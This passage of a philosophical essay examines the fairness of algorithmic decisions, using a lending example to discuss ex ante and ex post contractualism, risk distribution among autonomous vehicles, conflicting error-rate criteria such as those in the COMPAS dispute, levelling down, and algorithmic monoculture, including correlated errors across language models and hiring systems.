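A more direct way to avoid paralysis is to limit how finely an operator must sort people. The Precaution Thesis requires only reasonable precautions, and nobody can take precautions for a group they can't recognise. The view could therefore require an operator to consider only the groups it can identify in advance at a reasonable cost. This standard is vague, but under it the lender may not treat all 1,000 people as one group if it can easily see who has the trait. Nor must the lender guarantee that no individual will be newly wronged.

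If the lender can recognise the trait, it has a better option than using only the loan officers or only the machine. It can send the 100 people with the trait to the loan officers, who decide 10 of those cases wrongly, and let the machine decide the other 900, of which it gets 20 wrong. The total falls to 30 mistakes, half as many as the machine makes alone, and neither group's risk rises. An aggregationist would choose this arrangement too.

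### Risk before the event and harm after it

Now suppose that nobody can tell who has the trait. Each applicant then has a 10% chance of facing an error rate of 40% and a 90% chance of facing one of 2.2%. Her overall risk is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2.2%, or about 6%. Since this is lower than the 10% she faced before, every applicant has reason to prefer the machine. If somebody later discovers how to recognise the trait, 100 people will learn that their risk is 40% and will have a complaint. The machine won't have changed, so it is hard to say whether it became unfair with the discovery or had been unfair all along.

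Contractualists disagree about such cases, and *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) explains the two main positions. Ex ante contractualists judge a principle by the prospects it gives each person beforehand, so anyone who objects to a possible harm must discount it by how unlikely it is. Ex post contractualists judge a principle by how people's lives are expected to turn out, so whoever ends up worst off can object to the full harm. Scanlon first held the ex post view but later changed position, crediting the philosopher Johann Frick.

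Frick's main argument, which Rüger (2018) sets out and then criticises in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, concerns a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with one paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. The ex post view favours the first vaccine, because about 1,000 children would probably die with the second, and a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

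Frick asks what one would choose for a single child. Suppose that full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 and death is worth 0. The risky vaccine then has an expected value of 9.99, so anyone who cared only about her would choose it. The same reasoning applies to each of the other children. Frick argues that if the risky vaccine is the best choice for every child at the time of the decision, one can justify it to all of them. The lender can give its applicants the same justification as long as nobody can recognise the trait.

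The philosopher Sophia Reibetanz Moreau devised a case that seems to count against the ex ante view. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it and be injured. A villager could remove the mine but would catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. Each labourer has only a 1% chance of being injured, so on the ex ante view each one's complaint is a tenth as strong as the villager's, and the villager may leave the mine in place. Reibetanz Moreau argues that this is wrong because somebody will certainly be injured, and it shouldn't matter that nobody knows who.

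Rüger makes a similar objection using a vaccine that is certain to fail for 1,000 children because of their genes. If the doctors know who these children are, the ex ante view forbids the vaccine, since each of the 1,000 has an overwhelming complaint. But if the doctors test every child and then lose the results, each child has a 0.1% chance of being one of the 1,000, and the ex ante view permits the vaccine. Rüger finds it implausible that losing the results could make the vaccine permissible. The lender's case is very similar, with the unusual trait in place of the genes.

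Rüger also argues that the ex ante view brings back the aggregation that contractualists wanted to avoid. In one of Rüger's cases, a villain will either kill the hostage in a weak glass box or permanently but mildly disfigure 25 others in stronger boxes. If nobody knows who is in the weak box, killing that hostage gives each of the 26 slightly better prospects (9.62 against 9.52 on a ten-point scale). The advantage would grow with more hostages. The lender's numbers show why. When nobody can tell the applicants apart, each person's risk is the number of mistakes divided by 1,000, so whatever minimises the total also minimises each person's risk.

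Frick can reply that people are not always entitled to remain ignorant. He considers a vaccine that will harm some people, whom a very expensive test could identify. He argues that one may use the vaccine without testing because there are limits to what people must spend on finding out. This suggests that one may not skip a cheap test. A lender can compare error rates across the categories in its own records at little cost, so it could seldom use ignorance as an excuse.

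Frick also requires that each separate action be justifiable to everyone when it is taken. This is meant to rule out, for example, a scheme that picks a few people at random for dangerous medical experiments. The scheme might improve everybody's prospects before anyone is picked, but the doctors can't justify the experiment to a person who has been picked. Similarly, once the lender could recognise the trait, it would have to justify continued use of the machine to the 100 people who had it, and it couldn't do so by saying that they would have agreed before they knew they had it.

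Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, holds that people can have a full complaint even if nobody can identify them. In one case, a government must either cause a man in Florida to lose a leg or release dust over California that will kill the one resident with a particular genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that resident is, but they are certain to die if the dust is released, so Steuwer calls them doomed. If a roulette wheel picked the victim at random instead, that person would be luckless rather than doomed, and would have a weaker complaint because they had a very good chance of escaping.

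Steuwer supports this distinction with a story about a Second World War air base, although the writer who told it couldn't vouch for its truth. Only one in four pilots survived their missions. Under a proposed plan, half the planes would have carried more bombs and too little fuel to return, so the other half could have stayed behind and survival would have doubled to one in two. The base rejected the plan, and Steuwer thinks the plan would have been just as objectionable if no pilot had known which planes lacked the fuel to return.

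The distinction is relevant to machines because many of them always give the same answer to the same file. Once the lender has chosen its model and received the applications, 60 people are certain to get a wrong decision, even if nobody knows which 60. If the loan officers' mistakes depend on luck, every applicant has a 90% chance of a correct decision from them. Steuwer's view then seems to count against the machine even if its mistakes have nothing to do with an unusual trait. If the officers' mistakes are also settled in advance, perhaps because they share a prejudice, they doom 100 people and the machine only 60. The research on judges suggests that human decisions contain both sorts of mistake. A lender could also turn some doomed applicants into luckless ones by deciding doubtful cases by lottery. This might not prevent any mistakes, which is a reason to doubt that the distinction should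 matter much.

The ex post view has its own difficulties. Steuwer imagines a chemical that would save every Californian from losing a little finger but give each a 1 in 40 million risk of death. The chance that at least one person would die is 63% across the state, but just over 1% in a county of 450,000 people. An ex post contractualist might therefore have to forbid the state to release the chemical while permitting every county to do so, even though each resident would face the same risk either way. By the same reasoning, it might be wrong for one large bank to use a machine that many small banks could permissibly use.

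Suikkanen proposes combining the two views by counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they face. Even the 60 people with the trait whom the machine judges correctly would then have a complaint, because they too faced a 40% risk. Their complaint would be weaker than that of the 40 people the machine misjudges.

Few of these philosophers would protect individuals whatever the harm to others. Frick would rescue one trapped miner rather than reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for 100 other miners, although the safety work would be expected to save two lives. If there were 1,000 other miners and the work would be expected to save 20 lives, Frick thinks the numbers may become decisive. Steuwer also allows exceptions when enough is at stake. Rüger objects that a theory loses much of its point if its defenders appeal to the total whenever its own answers look wrong. The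 exceptions make the theory more believable in extreme cases, but they also mean that the number of people affected sometimes matters, as aggregationists claim.

### Sharing the risks of the road

Brian Berkey, who argued jointly with Bhargava that driving will become wrong once safer cars are equally available, proposes a less demanding principle for the period when driverless and ordinary cars share the roads. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, he argues that carmakers should spread the risks of the road as equally as possible among everyone motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a compelling moral reason not to. This principle forbids them to program cars to systematically favour their own occupants.

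Berkey illustrates the problem with the example of a bus that swerves around an animal on a cliffside road and into the path of a driverless car. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with about a 90% chance of going over the cliff and killing all 31 people on board. If the car drives into the cliff wall instead, its single occupant has about a 10% risk of death, and the people on the bus will almost certainly be fine. A car that always protected its occupant would stay in its lane.

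The people in driverless cars will probably be richer than the people in ordinary ones, at least at first. Berkey imagines that driverless cars have 70% fewer accidents, but that in crashes between the two types, people in ordinary cars die five times as often. Everyone might still be safer than before, as under policy G. Berkey objects because carmakers could have prevented at least as many deaths while sharing the remaining risk more equally. Simpson and Müller would choose H over G for the same reason, if they could.

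Carmakers might reply that nobody will buy a car that doesn't prioritize its occupants' safety. Berkey cites a 2016 survey of Americans in which most people preferred to buy cars that would protect them. Berkey concedes that unequal safety gains would be better than none, but expects that people will buy the fairer cars once they learn how safe they are. If that is too optimistic, something like G may be the best available option. Berkey also thinks that the duty not to sell cars that prioritize their occupants falls mainly on whichever company would be first to sell them. Once one company does, it is probably permissible for the others to follow, because their restraint would no longer change who bears the risk.

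Pedestrians and cyclists may be entitled to more than an equal share of safety. People who ride in cars create much more danger for others than people who walk or cycle, so Berkey suggests that car occupants should bear more of the risk. It might therefore be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even to save several of its occupants.

Despite the emphasis on equality, Berkey gives priority to reducing the total number of injuries and deaths, generally even when this leaves some people at greater risk. Berkey expects the two aims to conflict only rarely, because people seldom know in advance what position they will be in when a crash happens. An exception is someone who regularly drives along a road in the one direction in which minimising total harm endangers them, and that driver is in the same position as the 100 people with the unusual trait. Berkey's ranking makes an even spread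 of risk little more than a tie-breaker, so a lender that followed it would have to choose the machine in the example over a fairer one that made 61 mistakes. Simpson and Müller's conditions would forbid that choice if they apply to each group separately.

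## The view that mistakes must fall evenly on social groups

People who compare error rates between groups usually choose social groups, such as races and sexes. Past discrimination has left some of these groups poorer and more heavily policed than others, and a machine that makes more mistakes about their members adds to that undeserved disadvantage. On this view, if the unusual trait in the example were an ethnicity, an error rate of 40% for people with the trait and 2.2% for everyone else would be unfair even if the loan officers had done worse, because fairness depends on how the groups' error rates compare with each other.

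Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, use the hypothetical example of courts that convict 30% of the innocent Black men who stand trial and 20% of the innocent white men. Loi and colleagues think this seems unfair even to someone who learns that the difference is caused by something correlated with race rather than by race itself.

### Three kinds of evenness

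Suppose the lender's machine flags applicants it predicts will default. Its mistakes could fall evenly in at least three ways. Equal false positive rates mean it wrongly flags the same share of reliable borrowers in every group. Equal false negative rates mean it misses the same share of defaulters in every group. Equal predictive value means a flag is equally likely to be right in every group.

The choice between these criteria became a public dispute in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that a program called COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. American courts use COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, based on 137 facts that don't include race. *Machine bias* (Farič and Bratko, 2025) cites error rates for both groups. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, COMPAS wrongly rated 40.4% of Black defendants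 as likely to, compared with 25.4% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it wrongly rated 47.9% of white defendants as unlikely to, compared with 30.9% of Black defendants.

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the program was about equally accurate for both groups (64.9% and 65.7%) and that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Both sides had their facts right, but ProPublica looked at whether people had reoffended and then checked how COMPAS had rated them, while Northpointe grouped people by rating and checked how many reoffended.

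### Why the criteria conflict

A lender usually can't satisfy all three criteria at once. For example, it might have two groups of 2,000 applicants, where half of group A and a fifth of group B would default. In both groups, the machine flags 70% of the people who would default, so the false negative rate is 30%, and 80% of the people it flags would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
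| Would default | 1,000 | 400 |
| Would repay | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Defaulters flagged | 700 | 280 |
| Reliable borrowers flagged | 175 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

In group A, the 700 defaulters make up 80% of everyone flagged, so the machine must flag 175 of the group's 1,000 reliable borrowers, or 17.5%. In group B, it flags 70 of the 1,600 reliable borrowers, or about 4.4%. A reliable borrower in group A is therefore four times as likely to lose her loan by mistake, although a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups.

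The same steps give a general formula. Let p be the base rate, which is the share of a group that would default, let FNR be the false negative rate and let PPV be the predictive value of a flag. The machine correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of these people, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others, which is one in four when PPV is 80%. Dividing by the share who would repay, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

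FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same for two groups, only the first factor can differ, and it depends only on the base rate. The conflict disappears if the groups have equal base rates or if the machine predicts perfectly. A machine that never flagged a reliable borrower would also satisfy these three criteria, but the borrowers it approved would default more often in one group than in the other unless it also flagged every defaulter. Alexandra Chouldechova published a proof of this conflict in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for numerical scores.

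Equalising the false positive rates replaces one inequality with another. If the machine flagged 17.5% of reliable borrowers in group B, as it does in group A, it would flag 280 of them, which is also the number of defaulters it catches there. A flag would then be right 80% of the time in group A and 50% of the time in group B. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that when a score predicts different outcomes for different groups, decision makers have an incentive to treat people differently by group. A loan officer who knew these figures would have a reason to ignore more flags in group B than in group A.

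Farič and Bratko checked whether other methods would have avoided the pattern that ProPublica found. They used records of 6,150 Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida, to train several simple models, some of which used only a defendant's age and number of earlier offences. The models were 66.5% to 67.2% accurate. All of them wrongly flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who didn't reoffend (29% to 35%) than of the white ones (15% to 20%), and missed a larger share of the white reoffenders. People's mistakes on this task were skewed in the same direction. In an earlier experiment by Dressel and Farid, laypeople wrongly flagged 37.1% of the Black defendants who didn't reoffend and 27.2% of the white ones, although they didn't know the defendants' race.

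Farič and Bratko suspect that the pattern comes less from the choice of model than from the data and the society behind them, including racial disparities in arrests and sentencing. The formula partly supports this, since any method whose flags are about equally reliable for both groups, and which misses a similar share of reoffenders in each, will wrongly flag more people in the group with more recorded reoffending. But their results don't show that the pattern is unavoidable, because they didn't train any of the models to equalise error rates.

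### Coins, rooms and people

If the criteria conflict, either some unfairness is inevitable or fairness doesn't require all of them. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, defends the second answer with an imaginary case. Everyone receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. A program predicts heads for anyone whose label is above 0.5 and tails for everyone else. Nobody could make better predictions, and the program takes no account of the rooms. Suppose that the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest:

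| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictive value of "heads" | 75% | 60% |

The program makes twice as many mistakes in room B because the coins there are harder to predict. It seems perfectly fair, yet it violates 10 of the 11 statistical criteria that Hedden considers, even though the base rates are equal. Hedden concludes that none of the 10 is necessary for fairness. The remaining criterion is calibration, which requires that, in every group, the share of people with a given score who turn out positive match that score. Hedden still allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, for example because they suggest that a program is using a proxy for race. The remedy may also lie outside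 the program, in tax policy or in how people use its predictions.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) base their reply, *People are not coins*, on the fact that real machines can't read a person's chances from a label. Tossing a coin a thousand times shows how often it lands heads, but nobody can release the same defendant a thousand times. To estimate a 50-year-old's chance of dying of cancer within ten years, researchers have to follow many other 50-year-olds. Viganò and colleagues argue that judging someone by other people's records conflicts with that person's claim to be treated as an individual. Such judgments may therefore be fair only under extra conditions, and equal error rates could be one of them. Hertweck (2023), summarizing the paper, adds that the claim to individual treatment can give way when a prediction would prevent greater harm, but that the prediction must still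 be fair.

This reply shows at most that the question is still open, and it doesn't seem to apply to Hedden's second case. In that case, applicants are assigned at random to two rooms, and a program predicts which of them will default on a loan. The program can be any well-calibrated one, and it may well have learned from thousands of other borrowers. Its error rates could differ between the rooms without the program being unfair to anyone because of their room.

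Loi and colleagues reply more simply that rooms aren't social groups. Hedden grants that nobody has ever oppressed people for being in room B, but notes that a single counterexample refutes the claim that a criterion is necessary. That works against a requirement that covers every possible way of grouping people, but neither case refutes a requirement limited to social groups.

Some papers also question whether fairness requires calibration. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) rejects the common idea that calibration makes scores "mean the same thing" for members of different groups, and argues that it has no better claim than the other criteria to be a requirement of fairness. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that violating calibration is unfair only in some settings.

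### Which mistakes are unfair

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives error rates more weight than Hedden does. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she argues that the predictive value of a score helps people decide what to believe, whereas fairness usually concerns what they do. What they should do depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In one of her examples, a doctor recommends rabies shots for a baby after a bat gets into the house, even though the baby almost certainly doesn't have rabies, because an untreated infection would be fatal. Similarly, a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one.

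Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. For COMPAS, this ratio was about 1.3 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so the program erred towards caution with Black defendants and towards leniency with white ones. Hellman treats such a gap as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the program compounds an earlier injustice, but not as unfair in itself. The suspicion may be wrong, since the ratio also differs between Hedden's rooms, at 3 in room A and 1 in room B. Someone still has to rule out innocent explanations, such as one group having more cases that are hard to predict.

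Hellman also considers the complaint that a test is less accurate for one group than for another. Suppose an exam measures women's knowledge better than men's because it gives good grades to some men who don't know the material. A well-prepared man's good grade then doesn't distinguish him from these men. But if nobody who reads the grades knows which students are men, a well-prepared woman's good grade doesn't distinguish her from them either. Both can complain that a better exam was possible, but this is not a complaint that the exam treated men worse than women. Hellman doubts that anyone has a right to the best available test. If no one does, the reliable borrower whom the machine refuses can't complain merely because a better machine would have approved her.

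Loi and colleagues ask which criterion applies in which situation. They start from a case in which equal predictive value hides a large difference between groups. A teacher's grades are right two-thirds of the time for both Buddhist and Muslim students, whether the grade is an A or a B. Yet the teacher gives an A to 200 of the 201 Muslim students who deserve one and to only 2 of the 102 Buddhist students who do.

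One principle of fairness is that equally deserving people should have the same expected benefit whatever their social group. In symbols, E(U | g, j) = E(U | g′, j) for any two groups g and g′, where U is the benefit and j is the value of whatever justifies giving some people more of it, such as need or merit. Which fairness criterion follows from the principle depends on what U and j stand for. Suppose a city gives cash to children it predicts would otherwise leave school early. If U is whether the city pays a child and j is whether that child would in fact have left, the principle requires the city's error rates to be the same for every group.

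In another example, a company tells amateur drivers whether it is safe for them to race. The benefit is survival, and Loi and colleagues assume for the sake of the example that only drivers whom the company advised to race have a full claim to it. The principle then requires equal predictive value. They admit that this assumption is unusual, which makes their case for equal predictive value less convincing than their case for equal error rates.

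A loan looks more like the cash grant, because the loan is the benefit and the applicant's reliability justifies it. Reliable borrowers should then have the same chance of approval in every social group. But a loan can ruin someone who can't repay it, so the benefit depends on both the lender's decision and what happens afterwards. In such mixed cases, the principle requires neither criterion.

### Levelling down

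The lender could easily equalise error rates by making the machine as inaccurate for the 900 people without the trait as it is for the 100 with it, but this would help nobody. If equality is valuable in itself, such a change must be an improvement in at least one respect. Many people find that absurd, and philosophers call this argument against valuing equality in itself the levelling-down objection.

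A defender of equal error rates can reply that levelling down makes the machine fairer but is still wrong, because fairness isn't the only thing that matters. Loi and colleagues allow that fairness may have to be balanced against efficiency. Another reply is to replace equality with priority for the worst-off group. Loi and colleagues suggest exploring a version of their principle that would select whichever rule gives the most to the group that does worst among equally deserving people. This version would never make the machine worse for the 900 unless doing so helped the 100, and it would rank error rates of 30% and 1% above 35% for everyone.

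Levelling down may also be unnecessary. Hellman thinks the most promising way to reduce the unfairness is to make programs more accurate. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones, and a program with information about race could account for this. Hellman argues that American law restricts this less than many developers assume. Equally accurate models can also make different mistakes, as the two copies of an image classifier did, so a developer may find a fairer model that is no less accurate overall.

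Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, tested how much accuracy models lose when they must meet a fairness constraint. They used a COMPAS dataset with 60,789 records and searched through models that met the constraint to different degrees. When they required the models to rate equal shares of Black defendants and other defendants as low risk, accuracy for Black defendants fell from 76.0% to 52.5%. Requiring equal error rates reduced accuracy for Black defendants much less, from 73.8% to 69.2%, and raised it for the others from 80.4% to 81.7%. The dataset doesn't record who reoffended, and the models apparently learned to predict whether COMPAS had given a high or a low score. These percentages therefore measure agreement with COMPAS, not accuracy in predicting reoffending.

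A second dataset did record what happened over the next two years, so its results for 1,244 people are more informative. Constraining the error rates reduced the number of people wrongly rated high risk from 141 to 39, with falls both for Black defendants (from 96 to 27) and for others (from 45 to 12). Harmless people in both groups did better, so this isn't levelling down. However, the number rated low risk who then reoffended rose from 151 to 261. Although the total number of mistakes barely changed, from 292 to 300, more of the harm would now fall on victims of crime and less on harmless defendants.

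Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that people overstate even this drawback, because "reoffended" in these records means only that the police arrested someone again. If the police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, some of the apparent mistakes aren't mistakes. They cite evidence that Black and white Americans are equally likely to use marijuana illegally, but that the police arrest Black people for possession at about twice the rate. But nobody can observe who really offended, and they concede that a constraint could correct too much or too little. Bias against Black people in arrests also can't explain why the number of mistaken low-risk ratings rose from 89 to 128 among the other defendants.

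In an earlier study of American mortgage applications, a fairness constraint raised the number of Black applicants a model approved from 4,722 to 12,494. Approvals of other applicants rose too, by about 6%. Here lenders would bear much of the cost, although borrowers who couldn't keep up their payments would share it.

Some evidence suggests that people don't always see equal accuracy as fair. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate imaginary programs for detecting cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a program trained only on race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated three programs trained on both races: one was 88% accurate for both, one was 83% accurate for both, and one was 88% accurate for A and 78% for B. When participants had no figures for the separate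 programs, or the figures were equal, they preferred equal accuracy. When the figures differed, they tended to think it fairer to preserve the difference. The participants came mainly from a university engineering department, graduate dormitories and data science groups, so the result may not hold for the public. None of the options was pure levelling down, because the program with 83% accuracy for both races would help patients of race B.

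### When the trait cuts across every group

So far, the unusual trait has stood for an ethnicity, but now suppose it is unrelated to any social group. The 1,000 applicants belong to two ethnic groups of 500, and 50 people in each have the trait. In each group, the machine gets 20 of those 50 people wrong and 10 of the other 450, so its error rate is 6% for both. If the two groups also have the same base rate and the same mix of false positives and false negatives, the machine satisfies all three criteria. It would also pass the same tests for sex, age and disability, and for combinations of these groups, if the trait were spread evenly over them.

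The result changes if the trait is concentrated in one group. Suppose that 80 of the 100 people with the trait belong to a minority of 170. The machine then gets 34 members of the minority wrong (20%) and 26 of the other 830 people (about 3%). The same machine still makes the same 60 mistakes about people with the same traits, but it now fails the requirement that mistakes fall evenly on social groups.

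Loi and colleagues accept this difference. In one of their examples, courts acquit innocent people born on odd dates more often than innocent people born on even dates. They consider each wrongful conviction unjust, but they treat the effect of a birthday as luck and think the procedure can still be fair if this luck doesn't favour any social group. Their view also covers traits that reliably accompany membership of a social group. If a teacher grades young students' papers badly and one religious group has more young students, the grading is unfair to that group even though religion isn't the cause.

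A reliable borrower with the trait faces the same 40% risk in both versions of the example. In the second version, she can say that the machine is unfair to her ethnic group. In the first, she suffers only a disadvantage by kind, which no comparison of social groups will reveal, so on this view she has no complaint of unfairness.

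## The view that nobody may be shut out by an arbitrary trait

If a lender rejects a reliable borrower because of an unusual trait, she can usually apply somewhere else. But if every lender uses the same AI system, they will all make the same mistake. Some philosophers think this would wrong her even if the trait has nothing to do with any social group and the system rarely makes mistakes.

### Traits without a name

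People could end up in her position in many ways. A camera system may lose track of people with an unusual gait. A hiring program may misread a résumé because of its file format, or mark an applicant down for an irregular work history or an odd turn of phrase. The people affected have no shared history of mistreatment, and they may never find out what they have in common.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman explain how a machine can acquire arbitrary rules. A model may overfit, learning accidental patterns in its training data along with real ones. One image classifier told wolves from dogs largely by the snow in the background, because people often photograph wolves in snow. A program that seemed to diagnose pneumonia had learned to detect the word PORTABLE, which the ambulance's scanner stamped on its images. If the few graduates of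 Williams College in a lender's records all happened to default, the lender's model might reject every later applicant from Williams. A rule could also combine several features, such as purple shoelaces, a square forehead and a habit of scratching one's right ear, which would make it very hard to guess.

A system can also fail people because it has no way to record a relevant fact. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a program that assessed whether ill people qualified for a state-funded caregiver. One question asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee.

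### One arbitrary decision

Creel and Hellman argue that a single lender or employer usually wrongs nobody by using an arbitrary rule. They consider several meanings of "arbitrary". It could mean unpredictable, but a lender owes applicants predictability only in special cases, such as when it has promised to use certain criteria. It could mean not following a rule, but programs follow rules. Most plausibly, it means unreasonable, in that the method used to decide doesn't serve the decision maker's own goals. A lender that wants profit but turns away good customers from Williams is arbitrary in this sense.

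One wrong refusal proves little about a method, so the borrower would have to show that, on the evidence available, another method would serve the lender better over many cases. Even then, Creel and Hellman find her complaint odd, since it amounts to saying that the lender had a duty to her to pursue its own profit more efficiently. A lender that refuses her because of her race does wrong her, but that is because race is a bad reason. Racial discrimination can even be profitable, in which case it isn't arbitrary in this sense.

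She might appeal instead to the principle of treating like cases alike. Creel and Hellman reply that cases are alike only relative to a purpose. A short woman and a tall man who make widgets equally well are alike for a widget company's purposes but not for a men's basketball team's. If the company's program picks the woman and rejects the man, it has selected widget makers poorly, so his complaint is again that the company served its own goals badly.

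The textbook chapter disagrees, arguing that choosing people by a coin toss or the colour of their sneakers is disrespectful when they have a lot at stake, even if they can try elsewhere. This seems right about an employer that knows its method is worthless. It is less convincing about a lender whose machine is the best available but has learned one baseless rule among many sound ones. Requiring a rational basis may also protect people very little. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that data analysis can make almost any attribute look relevant, so a machine may pass this test too easily.

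American law requires government decisions to have a rational basis, but it generally doesn't hold private companies to that standard. According to the textbook chapter, the law treats governments differently because people can't turn to another one. Borrowers would be in much the same position if every lender used the same model.

### The same rule everywhere

Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary rule becomes a moral problem when it shuts someone out of most of the jobs or loans she could seek. Many theories of justice object to such exclusion, whether because it limits people's freedom, leaves them among the worst off or places them beneath others. Anyone who causes this much harm needs a justification. A baseless rule has none, and even a sound rule is justified only by serving the lenders' goals, which may not be enough. The objection is therefore mainly to uniformity, and it grows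 stronger as more lenders share a tool and as the opportunity matters more. It applies even if the tool meets the usual criteria of fairness between groups and shuts out only one person.

Humans also use arbitrary rules to make decisions, but they don't all use the same ones. Suppose that ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they share a model that always gives the same answer about the same applicant, the chance is 10%.

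Now suppose that the 1,000 people in the running example are all reliable borrowers and that each of them applies to ten lenders:

| How the lenders decide | Wrongful refusals | People refused by all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers, independent mistakes | 1,000 | Almost certainly none |
| Ten machines with equal error rates, independent mistakes | 600 | Almost certainly none |
| One shared machine | 600 | 60 |

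The shared machine leaves 60 people with no loan at all, 40 of whom have the unusual trait, even though it issues fewer refusals in total than the loan officers. With ten separate machines that each get 40% of the people with the trait wrong, someone with the trait has only about a 1 in 9,500 chance of being refused by all ten. So a high error rate for one kind of case shuts people out only if the machines also get the same individuals wrong.

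Independent mistakes also help people who should be refused. If ten lenders each wrongly approve 10% of the applicants who would default, 65% of those applicants will find a lender, compared with 10% if the lenders all use the same system. Lenders who noticed the losses would probably become stricter, and reliable borrowers would then lose some of their protection.

### Whether models share their mistakes

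Real lenders and employers fall somewhere between full independence and sharing a single system. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) described a common concern that a shared algorithm could lock particular applicants out of a market. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues' *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) called this problem outcome homogenization and proposed measuring it by dividing the share of people whom every system failed by the share expected if the systems failed independently. On three datasets, training models on the same data reliably raised this ratio. Building them from the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

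Commercial systems showed the same pattern. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined nine of them on eleven datasets of images, speech and text. On one set of 2,000 spoken commands, three systems got 22%, 26% and 47% wrong. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have misunderstood about 2.7% of the commands, but all three misunderstood 12.9%. When one system improved, only about 10% of its gains were on cases that both of its rivals got wrong, although these made up 27% of the cases where it could have improved.

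Language models also share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement is expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But pairs of more accurate models agreed more in their mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so better models may exclude fewer people but be more likely to exclude the same ones.

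Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that used various language models to choose the top quarter of applicants for a job. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable, so the share wrongly excluded would be lower.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tried to separate agreement about merit from shared prejudice. They had ten fairly small open models choose between pairs of invented candidates in 76 occupations, and varied the name and graduation date on one candidate's profile. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. The models excluded 5.6% of candidates before post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and 17.3% after it. Random choice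 would have excluded about 1%.

Most of the added agreement seems to have come from the models judging qualifications the same way, which may not be a mistake. However, the models excluded 20.1% of the older candidates and 14.5% of the younger ones with otherwise identical profiles, a difference that looks like a shared error.

A second opinion from another AI may be a weak safeguard. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI grader, although disagreement among the human raters may explain part of this overlap.

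### What happened to real applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from actual hiring. It draws on records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position compared their play with that of current employees. Employers usually rejected anyone whom the model didn't recommend.

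About 10% of the people who applied to four positions got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If each position had independently rejected the average share of applicants (42%), these figures would have been roughly 3% and 0.02%. One reason for the difference is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could hurt their applications to several employers.

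Even so, nobody in the study's simulation was shut out completely. When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. Applicants would have had to try 25 positions to bring their chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent. The study didn't measure whether the rejected applicants could do the jobs, so the shared rejections it found may not have been mistakes.

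It is harder to show that human employers are more varied. Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which researchers had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. They found that rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. But the experimenters had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. The reanalysis also had to treat different résumés as one person's if they shared a name and certain other details.

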